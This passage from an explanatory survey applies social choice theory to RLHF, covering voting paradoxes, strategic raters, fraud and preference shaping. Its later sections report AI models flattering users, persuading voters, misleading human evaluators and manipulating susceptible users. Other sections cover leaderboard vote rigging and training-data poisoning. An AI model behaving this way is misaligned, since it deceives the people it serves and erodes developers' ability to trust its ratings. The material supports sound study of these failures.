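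Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can also fail in some more flexible reward models, including small neural networks with limits on the size of their weights. They prove that unanimity holds for the simple weighted-sum model if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all involve differences of the same size. Comparisons in real datasets are much less even, so the result is a reason to collect data more carefully but does not yet show how to do so. Even with ideal data, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

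Other researchers change how the reward model is fitted. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider the answers that the reward model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most head-to-head wins. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a small correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest corrections that restore unanimity and, as far as cycles permit, majority preferences. The corrections can't apply to new answers, so a second version of the method also adds a penalty for each comparison that the model's weights get wrong without them. This reduces the weights' mistakes but can require larger corrections. On one real dataset, the resulting model contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16 percent less often than the standard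 fit.

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training methods that imitate Copeland's rule and another classical voting rule. This lets a developer choose a voting rule instead of using whichever one a statistical formula implies. Every rule in their comparison still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as expected from Arrow's theorem.

### Choosing at random when majorities cycle

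No reward model can represent a cycle of preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that matches the first two majorities must score A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, which puts A 1.39 above C, although most raters prefer C to A. The standard fit does best by scoring all three equally, as if nobody had a preference.

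Dong and colleagues also find that a reward model that distinguishes more features of answers can expose more cycles. A model that doesn't distinguish A from C, for example, can't expose this cycle. In their experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Another response is to choose among the answers at random. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no other way of choosing can beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the council's cycle, it gives each project a one-third chance. Suppose instead that A beats B by 55 to 45 percent, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. The maximal lottery then picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time.

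If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. With the five raters above, it would pick A every time, although two of them think A is the worst answer. The lottery removes C's influence on the choice between A and B, but it can also let a bare majority always get its choice.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to training. It uses a preference model that predicts which of two answers raters would choose, instead of a reward model that scores single answers. Training compares the AI model's answers with those from other versions of itself and moves it toward a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any rival. This method also has the best worst-case guarantee on average well-being (see the earlier discussion of distortion).

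The method has drawbacks. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and when majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer another answer to whichever one is given. Comparing every pair of 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions, while a reward model needs only 100 scores, so in practice training compares answers with a few others at a time and may only approximate the ideal mix. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

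Choosing at random suits a chatbot better than a council. A chatbot answers the same question many times, so each answer in the mix gets used. The council will build only one project, and whichever it picks, two of its three members will prefer the same alternative.

### Is universal alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws a much stronger conclusion from these theorems, including Arrow's: RLHF cannot align an AI model with everyone's values. Mishra also concludes that no single voting rule can be the right one for training a model democratically, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use.

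The recommendation is sound, because even a small choice, such as discarding minority labels, can change which answer wins. But Arrow's theorem gives no special reason to distrust RLHF. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit has no dictator, satisfies unanimity and produces a consistent ranking. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but so do many election rules, and this no more makes democratic training impossible than it does democratic elections.

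Mishra's other argument uses a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen showed that a rule can't always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide one private matter for themselves. Mishra illustrates it with two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" third. The other ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" third.

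In Mishra's example, a rule can respect both raters' rights without contradiction, although Mishra says it can't. The rights put "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". Both raters prefer "complicated" to "fascist", which is consistent with that order. The rule can therefore choose "not fascist" without overriding either rater's right or any shared preference.

A working example needs people who care about each other's private affairs, as in Sen's original example about a scandalous novel. Suppose a chatbot can write an erotic story for Paul, for Lena or for neither. Paul would prefer that nobody got the story, but would rather read it himself than let Lena enjoy it. Lena would like to read it, but would prefer that prudish Paul had to.

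- Paul decides what his own chatbot writes, so "neither" beats "Paul".
- Lena decides what hers writes, so "Lena" beats "neither".
- Both of them prefer "Paul" to "Lena".

These three judgments form a cycle, so every option is ruled out. The same conflict would arise just as easily over library books. One reasonable response is to give less weight to what people want others to read, even when they agree about it.

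Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that RLHF differs from the elections that such theorems usually describe:

- An election has a fixed list of candidates, while the number of possible answers is unlimited.
- Voters can usually consider every candidate, while each rater sees a small sample of answers.
- An election picks a winner, while a reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated.

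They conclude that some conditions from voting theory apply with adjustment, while others have no clear counterpart. They also caution that Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that decisions based on direct public input are unworkable, because which conditions are desirable depends on the decision.

Arrow's theorem still applies to RLHF despite these differences. For any three answers to one request, a method that turns raters' rankings into scores has to break one of the theorem's conditions. An unlimited supply of answers can make the problem worse, because the developer decides which ones to sample. But the differences affect how much a violation matters. If two answers are almost equally good, few users will care that a third one changed which of them ranks higher.

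Mishra is right that one AI model can't satisfy everyone. If one user wants a blunt answer to a question and another wants a gentle one, a chatbot that answers both the same way will disappoint at least one of them. This is clear without a theorem, and it doesn't imply that every way of settling the disagreement is equally unfair.

### Whether markets escape

Arrow held that neither markets nor voting could be relied on to produce a consistent social ranking. Markets can seem to avoid this problem because a bakery, for example, can sell rye to one customer and white bread to another without deciding which loaf the town prefers.

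In "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets" (1954), Buchanan objected that markets aren't meant to produce a consistent social ranking. Individuals have goals and rank their options, but a society has no goals apart from theirs, so there is no reason to expect its choices to form such a ranking. The mix of goods a market produces results from many separate decisions, and nobody chooses it as a whole.

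Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles under majority rule. If the council builds the road this year, a different majority can replace it with the park next year, so no group has to lose forever. The argument is good when a decision is easy to reverse. It is weaker for decisions that are harder to undo, such as building a road or, especially, going to war.

Buchanan's objection works when people can have different things without affecting each other, but it doesn't help much when everyone must live with the same result. Air quality, street plans and the treatment of hens are the same for everyone in a town, whatever each person buys. In the egg model described earlier, 100 shoppers each buy caged eggs although all of them would prefer a ban. Each shopper freely chooses her own eggs, but together they reach a result that they all rank below a ban, which is close to the conflict Sen described.

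Even for private goods, what a customer can buy depends partly on what other customers want. A publisher, for example, needs enough buyers to cover the cost of a print run.

### A different model for each person

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways developers can give an AI model some of the market's flexibility. Developers can train separate reward models for groups of raters with similar preferences, train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the disagreement in the data, or adjust one model to each user. Few users supply enough ratings to train their own reward model, so these methods usually describe each person as a mix of a few common patterns and estimate the mix from a handful of choices.

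In the five-rater example, the three raters whose favorite is answer A could get A, and the two whose favorite is answer B could get B. C would have no influence on the result. Mishra similarly recommends that developers build models for particular groups and tasks instead of one model for everybody.

Personalization also works poorly for users whose tastes don't fit any mix of the common patterns. Halpern and colleagues warn that a chatbot fitted closely to one user may reinforce what she already believes and narrow the range of information she sees.

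The larger limit is that a chatbot's answers can affect people other than the user. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that developers can personalize from judgments that must apply to all users. Developers can let each user choose grams or cups for recipes because the choice affects almost nobody else. If a chatbot helps a user write a convincing fake of a neighbor's voice, that affects the neighbor, who isn't part of the conversation.

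Somebody has to decide which questions belong in which group, and people disagree about that too. One user may regard frank medical advice as a private matter, while another worries that it would harm a vulnerable teenager. A developer can let each user choose a tone, but it needs a single rule about what its chatbot will refuse to do for anyone.

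## Strategic and fraudulent signals

Every rule for combining preferences relies on what people report, and people sometimes gain by reporting something false. A voter may misreport her own preference by backing a candidate she likes less, because her favorite can't win. A seller may add false participants by posting reviews under invented names. A party may buy other people's signals by paying them to vote its way. A defense against one of these can be useless against another. For example, an identity check at a polling station stops impostors but not voters who have taken bribes.

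### Voting for a second choice

When the town council votes first between the park and the library, and then between the winner and the road, the road wins if everyone votes honestly. The road is Ana's last choice, so she does better if she votes for the library in the first round, even though she prefers the park. The library then wins both rounds with her vote and Ben's, and Ana gets her second choice.

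Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, independently in 1975, proved that voters can manipulate almost every voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, allow any rankings, and let at least three different options win. Under any such rule, either one person's favorite always wins or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

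A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain this way. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Rules that use chance can also be strategyproof. If the council draws one member's name at random and builds her favorite project, no member gains by lying. But Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that chance allows little beyond this. Every strategyproof rule that mixes voting with chance is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking or chooses between two fixed options.

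The theorem doesn't show how often voters find these opportunities. Ana, for example, had to know how Ben and Chloe would vote. Some researchers hoped that working out a successful lie would be too hard even for a computer. Shah explains in lecture notes that this is a weak defense because, even under rules where the calculation is hard in the worst case, it may be easy in most real elections. The calculation is never hard under the Borda count or the standard Copeland rule, the two rules that reward models can end up following.

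### Small buyers, large traders and public goods

Shoppers can misreport too, by pretending to want less than they do. Suppose a bakery lowers its price until it has sold all 3,000 rye loaves, and each loaf a customer declines lowers the price by a sixth of a cent. A household buys four loaves at $6 each, and the fourth is worth $6.50 to it. If the household declined the fourth, it would save a total of half a cent on the other three but forgo a 50-cent gain on the fourth.

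A hotel chain that buys 1,500 of the loaves, by contrast, can gain by buying fewer. If it declines 300, the price falls by 50 cents and it saves $600 on the other 1,200. Even if each of the 300 was worth $6.50 to the chain, 50 cents more than the original price, it loses only $150 by declining them, for a net gain of $450.

Azevedo and Budish's *Strategyproofness for "Price Takers" as a Desideratum for Market Design* separates manipulations that vanish as a market grows from those that persist. The household's manipulation is the kind that vanishes. The criterion in their *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2017) requires only that honesty be approximately the best choice in a large enough market, which is much easier to meet than strategyproofness.

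A single voter's influence also shrinks as the electorate grows, but she loses almost nothing by misstating her preference, while the household goes without a loaf it wanted. A Nader supporter in Florida in 2000 who preferred Gore to Bush therefore had a reason to vote for Gore, however small the chance that one vote would decide the result.

With a public good, a larger group makes lying more attractive. Suppose a street lamp costs $300 and is worth $5 to each of 100 households. The town asks each household what the lamp is worth to them, builds it if the answers total at least $300, and divides the cost in proportion to the answers. If every household is honest, each pays $3. A household that answers $0 pays nothing and still gets the lamp, because the others' answers total $495. But if more than 40 households do this, the town doesn't build the lamp, even though it is worth $500 to the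 households in total.

### When a rater gains by exaggerating

A contractor who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie about which answer she prefers, though she may click carelessly to finish sooner. But activists, competitors' employees and users who press a thumbs-down button may care a great deal about what the chatbot learns.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that raters can have a reason to misreport because reward models rank answers by their Borda count. In the earlier example of five raters, three liked A best, but B came first because it won 70 percent of its comparisons and A won 60 percent. If two of those three falsely claim to prefer C to B, and don't change their answers comparing A and B, B's share falls to 50 percent and A comes first.

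Raters can also gain by exaggerating when a developer estimates how much each rater cares and adds up the results. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Suppose Rosa cares only about detail and Sam only about warmth. One style of answer has 0.5 of each, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater, a total of 1. Another has 0.75 of detail and no warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to Rosa and nothing to Sam.

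Rosa can label answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail. The balanced style then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer picks the detailed style. Rosa's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can destroy almost all the achievable welfare under one such method.

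A rater can exaggerate a preference without stating an amount. If she picks an answer 95 percent of the time instead of her honest 73 percent, the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores rises from 1 point to 2.9. Methods that measure strength of preference therefore give raters another way to mislead.

Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to strategic labels than these examples suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot that chooses between two answers to each request. They assume that raters always pick the answer they prefer, that people value answers by a weighted sum of features, and that the training comparisons match the choices the chatbot will face. Under these assumptions, standard RLHF serves each person exactly as well, on average, as picking a random rater for every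 request and following her choice, so a rater can only lose by giving a false label. The incentive to lie returns when training searches many answers for the one with the highest score, as it did with A, B and C.

### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, or 2.5 percent with 40 raters. The proof treats training as an election and applies Gibbard's results. A strategyproof method has to either follow one rater, who may want the opposite of what the others do, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be nearly worthless.

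The researchers get around this limit by using medians and assuming that the AI model can vary each feature of an answer independently of the others. Suppose three raters want an answer's level of detail to be 2, 5 and 9. If the developer uses the average, 5.3, the third rater can raise it to 9 by claiming to want 20. The median stays at 5 if she gives any number above 5. The researchers' method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the AI model that does best under the most pessimistic reading of the data. A rater's possible gain from lying then shrinks toward zero as she supplies more comparisons.

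With enough raters and comparisons, the method also approaches the best achievable welfare, but only if the median preference is close to the average. In the chatbot example with three users, the gains from picture descriptions were 10, −2 and −2. The median is −2, so a median rule would omit the descriptions, as a majority vote would. Using the median limits the influence of people who exaggerate, but also of people who really do care more.

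Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the cost of one strategyproof rule on real preferences. The rule, called *random dictatorship*, picks a person at random and does what she wants, and the researchers show how to build its average effect into a single AI model. Compared with the best achievable total, it lost:

- 16 percent of welfare in choices about who should receive a kidney
- 26 percent in choices between chatbot answers, with 2,387 raters
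- 31 percent in choices about where to send donated food
- 42 percent in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare

The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In theory it has no limit, because a small group may care intensely about something the majority mildly opposes, but these datasets contained no extreme case of this kind. Welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the alternatives. A loss of 26 percent is large if raters are mostly honest, and it is measured against an ideal that a developer could reach only if they were.

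Honest reports can be much easier to secure when they can later be checked against the facts. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who judge an AI model's traffic reports. The platform later checks road sensors and gives more weight to drivers who were right. They prove that honest reporting is then each driver's best strategy, and that the average error relative to the most accurate driver shrinks toward zero over time. This kind of check isn't available for matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better.

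### Fraud in markets

Fake reviews change what people buy, though they don't alter prices directly. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Sellers typically refunded the purchase after a five-star review, so a fake review cost them little more than the product. Ratings and sales rose at first. After the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many buyers had been misled. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023.

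Traders can also fake demand. In *spoofing*, a trader places large orders that he intends to cancel, so that others think the price is about to move. JPMorgan Chase agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million for about eight years of spoofing in metals and US government debt. In *wash trading*, a trader buys from himself to make a market look busy. Lin William Cong and colleagues estimated in 2023 that wash trading made up more than 70 percent of reported trading on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. They found no such pattern on regulated exchanges, which is good evidence that supervision reduces it.

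### Bought votes and hidden campaigns

Voter fraud is rare in American elections. The Associated Press looked for it in six contested states after the 2020 election and found fewer than 475 potential cases among about 25 million ballots. Each fraudulent ballot adds one vote, and the person who casts it risks prison, so stealing a large election this way would take thousands of people willing to commit a crime.

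Vote buying is a more serious threat in some countries. Before Moldova's 2024 referendum on joining the European Union, police said a network led by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had enlisted about 130,000 people and that $15 million had arrived from Russia in September alone. That is about $115 per person. Shor denied wrongdoing. The pro-EU side won by about 10,500 votes, so the result would have been reversed if about 5,300 of its voters had switched sides.

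Campaign spending is mostly legal and pays for advertising, not votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Money seems to be better at getting politicians' attention. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting when they knew donors would be there. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterm elections.

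In an *influence operation*, the organizers hide who they are, often by posing as ordinary citizens online. These false participants join the debate but don't cast votes. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. But a campaign can reach many people without persuading them. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1 percent of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of exposure to Russian accounts in 2016. They found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The most exposed users were strong Republicans, so the campaign had few votes to change among them.

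### Rigged leaderboards and poisoned feedback

On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed AI models, and the site ranks the models by the resulting scores. A high rank attracts customers and investors. The site hides the names to stop people from voting for a favorite company, but a model's style can reveal its identity.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulates attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. With more than 190 models on the site, any one model appears in only about 1 percent of comparisons, so an attacker who waits for it wastes most of his effort. Rigging comparisons between other models works better, because each model's score depends on how its rivals do against each other. In the simulation, a few hundred false votes were enough to raise a model's rank. The result shows that the ranking was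 vulnerable, not that anyone rigged it. The site has since added defenses.

Developers can also improve their rank without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed several of the paper's findings. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes would remove this error, but they wouldn't measure the public model if the developer released a different one from the one it tested. A version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version it released ranked 32nd.

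Training feedback is open to similar attacks. In *data poisoning*, someone who controls enough accounts could submit false labels to make a chatbot worse, to favor a product or political view, or to plant bad behavior that appears only in rare situations. There is little public evidence about how often this happens to commercial chatbots, partly because only developers can see the labels.

### Catching false signals

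A false label is harder to recognize than a bribe or a spoofed order, because it looks the same as an honest minority opinion. An exchange keeps a record of who placed and canceled each order, and a vote buyer has to approach thousands of people, any of whom may go to the police.

Developers usually check raters by inserting comparisons with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a version for unpaid users, in which the developer shows them answers from a stronger and a weaker AI model and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker one. This would catch people who click at random. It would also penalize users who honestly like the weaker model's style, as InstructGPT's screening penalized applicants who disagreed with the researchers. An attacker could pass the check by answering honestly on everything except the topic he cares about.

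The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a defense that requires agreement among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, publishes a note only if raters from different political camps find it helpful. A thousand new accounts that all vote the same way have little effect under this rule, though patient attackers could build a varied voting history first.

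Elections use secret ballots to deter vote buying, since a buyer who can't see the ballot can't tell how the seller voted. The historians Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser found that when New York adopted the secret ballot around 1890, parties shifted from buying votes to paying their opponents' supporters to stay home, which they could still check. Developers of AI models, by contrast, have to record who gave each label so they can detect raters who lie or one person using fifty accounts. An employer or a government could use the same record to see which rater gave an unwelcome answer.

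## When the system being judged shapes the judgments

A purchase, ballot or rating can accurately reflect a person's preference and still mislead if the firm, candidate or AI model being judged helped to form that preference. Preferences are *endogenous* when the system meant to serve them also forms or changes them.

A bakery could shape its customers' judgments of its bread in several ways. It could hand out free slices of sour rye until people who disliked the taste come to enjoy it, which changes what they want. It could put up a sign claiming that rye prevents heart disease, which changes what they believe. Or it could put a $9 loaf next to the $6 one so that $6 looks cheap, which changes only what they compare. An inspector can check the sign against medical evidence, and a customer can find more loaves to compare at another shop, but no similar test exists for a taste that somebody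 has acquired.

Even asking people what they prefer can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were the same. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand. A rater who hesitates between two answers may therefore partly create the preference she reports by choosing one.

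### Do producers create the wants they satisfy?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known argument that they do in his book *The Affluent Society*. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, one of its chapters, reasons as follows:

1. The case for producing more goods rests on how urgently people want them.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.
3. In a rich society, production itself creates many wants, because people want what their neighbors have bought and because firms advertise.
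4. The urgency of those wants therefore can't justify the production that created them.

Galbraith compares economists who ignore that production can create the wants it satisfies to someone who raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor keeps running people over to fill them. He concludes that a society may be no better off for producing more, because its wants have grown with its output.

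The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them, but denied that this makes the wants less important. Apart from the desire for food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from others. The pleasure of reading Jane Austen's novels is just as real even though nobody wanted them before novels existed.

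Hayek also denied that a producer can *determine* what people want. Each firm's advertising competes with that of its rivals and with the example of friends and neighbors. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer had that control.

Hayek was right that a learned want can matter as much as an innate one, but his example of literature favors his argument. Suppose an advertisement makes a man ashamed of his teeth, which lowers his well-being by 5, and a $40 whitening kit raises it by 5 again. He has spent $40 to feel as he did before the advertisement. A reader who discovers Austen, however, gains a pleasure she hadn't missed before. Sales records don't distinguish these cases, because both people bought willingly.

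Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, uses the term *manipulation externality* for an unpriced change that one party makes to another's preferences. When a factory pollutes a river, we can use the neighbors' preferences to estimate the damage, but we lose that measure when a firm changes the preferences themselves.

### Wanting what is available

Preferences can also change without a persuader. In the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the aim is to give everyone what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss to him, because he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences of this kind *adaptive*.

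Adjusting to one's circumstances isn't always a mistake. A violinist who loses her hearing may deliberately take up painting and come to love it, and she can explain exactly why she paints. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox who decides the grapes are sour is different because the influence on him is covert, meaning he can't be aware of the real explanation for his preference. If he admitted that he thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, he could hardly go on thinking so.

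Prices, votes and ratings all record adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to fit what seems available, as if they were ordinary ones. In a town that has never had a good bus service, few residents may ask candidates for one. Blind users who no longer expect a chatbot to describe pictures may stop asking it to, and its developer will then see little demand for descriptions.

### How much advertising and AI models persuade

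Hayek's argument depends on his view that one producer can't do much to determine what people want. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales for 288 brands. For more than 80 percent of the brands, a little more advertising would have cost more than it earned, and only a third of the brands made money on their advertising overall. These results support Hayek's view. They are weaker evidence against Galbraith, because the study didn't test whether decades of advertising by all firms have led people to want more goods.

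Political advertising also seems to have little effect. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They found no measurable effect on political attitudes, knowledge or behavior. One comparison suggested an effect on voting for Donald Trump, but the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute gives reasons to doubt it, including that people's opinion of Trump didn't change. The 49 field experiments on campaign contact described earlier also found no average effect in general elections. But the Facebook and Instagram study removed both sides' ads at once, so their effects could have offset each other.

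Conversations with AI models have had larger effects. In a 2025 study, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads measured in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

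Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, also in 2025, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models included many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

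Participants in both studies were recruited to have a conversation and gave their opinions right afterward. Voters at home can close the chat and will also hear from the other side, so the effect on real elections is probably smaller.

### How training for approval produces flattery

Training can reward persuasion even if no developer intends it. *Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

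Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans, many of which have a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. Suppose also that 60 percent of raters prefer the flattering answer, because it is more pleasant or because they miss the flaw themselves. The reward model then scores the flattering answer about 0.4 higher than the honest one.

Suppose also that the chatbot flattered people 10 percent of the time before training. In the earlier example, the trained model matched the raters' 73 percent. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, flattery here rises to only 14 percent. With a tenth of that penalty, it rises to 86 percent, although 40 percent of the raters wanted honesty. If agreeing with the user wins comparisons about business plans and poems, the reward model may also give agreement high scores on medical questions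 that no rater saw.

Sycophancy is harder to avoid when users do the rating. A contractor comparing two answers about a stranger's business plan isn't flattered by either, but a user who presses the thumbs-up button may have just read that her own plan is brilliant. If so, the answer has affected both her opinion of the plan and her rating of the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update, released on April 24 and 25, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

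The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the chatbot's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

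This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. But the update flattered the users who tested it, so their approval was poor evidence that it served them well.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let worries about a chatbot's behavior block a release even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help when people come to regret following bad advice, but it won't help if the chatbot gradually changes what satisfies them.

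### Experiments on misleading people

Researchers had seen similar effects in experiments before the update. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train AI models on reading questions and programming tasks, and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training made answers more convincing but no more correct. After it, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming tasks.

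That same year, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else well. A developer who looked only at typical conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

In a 2025 follow-up with real people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would have rewarded the model for answers that made people less willing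 to make amends.

### Which version of a person should count?

If an AI system can change what people want, its developer has to decide which version of a person should judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. Standard training uses one reward function to score every action. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward as $R_\theta(a)$, where $a$ is the AI system's action and $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, which the action can change. The total for a three-day plan is then

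$$R_\theta(a_1)+R_\theta(a_2)+R_\theta(a_3)$$

and someone has to choose which $\theta$ to use in each term.

In their example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing leaves him with his usual views or returns him to them. With his usual views, Bob values a day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a day with them at 100 and a day without at −100. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, which the table applies to the case where Bob starts with his usual views.

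| Whose judgment counts | Show them for three days | Never show them | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob on each day, as he is that day | 100 | 30 | Show |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 | Show |
| Bob at the start | −300 | 30 | Don't show |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI system | −300 | 30 | Don't show |
| Bob on each day, but the plan must leave his views as they would have been | Not allowed | 30 | Don't show |
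| Bob today, ignoring later days | −100 | 10 | Don't show |
| One version of Bob, chosen in advance | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 | Depends on the version |
| Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the AI system did nothing | Not allowed | 30 or −300 | Don't show |

Judging each day by Bob's views on that day favors converting him, because two days at 100 outweigh the first day at −100. Recommendation systems that train on clicks work roughly this way. Judging by his final views favors converting him even more. Carroll and colleagues compare this second rule to RLHF, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

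The rules that protect Bob have other drawbacks. Judging by his starting views, or only by his current ones, would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Judging by starting views can also make a person miserable. If someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even an unhappy one, the AI system would endlessly encourage them to write, and they would hate the life. Judging by the views Bob would have had without the AI system also prevents it from helping him improve them, as a good teacher might. Requiring that no version of him do worse often leaves the AI system with no permitted action. Choosing one version in advance works only if the developer already knows which version is right.

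Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energized she wants the nudges. The rules that protect Bob also leave Diana without the nudges. No rule that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently, which is a strong argument against looking for a universal formula.

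A developer could look at more than the numbers, though. Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests one difference between Diana's case and Bob's. Diana can know exactly what the trainer did and still be glad of it, while Bob might drop his new beliefs if he saw how the AI system had selected the evidence.

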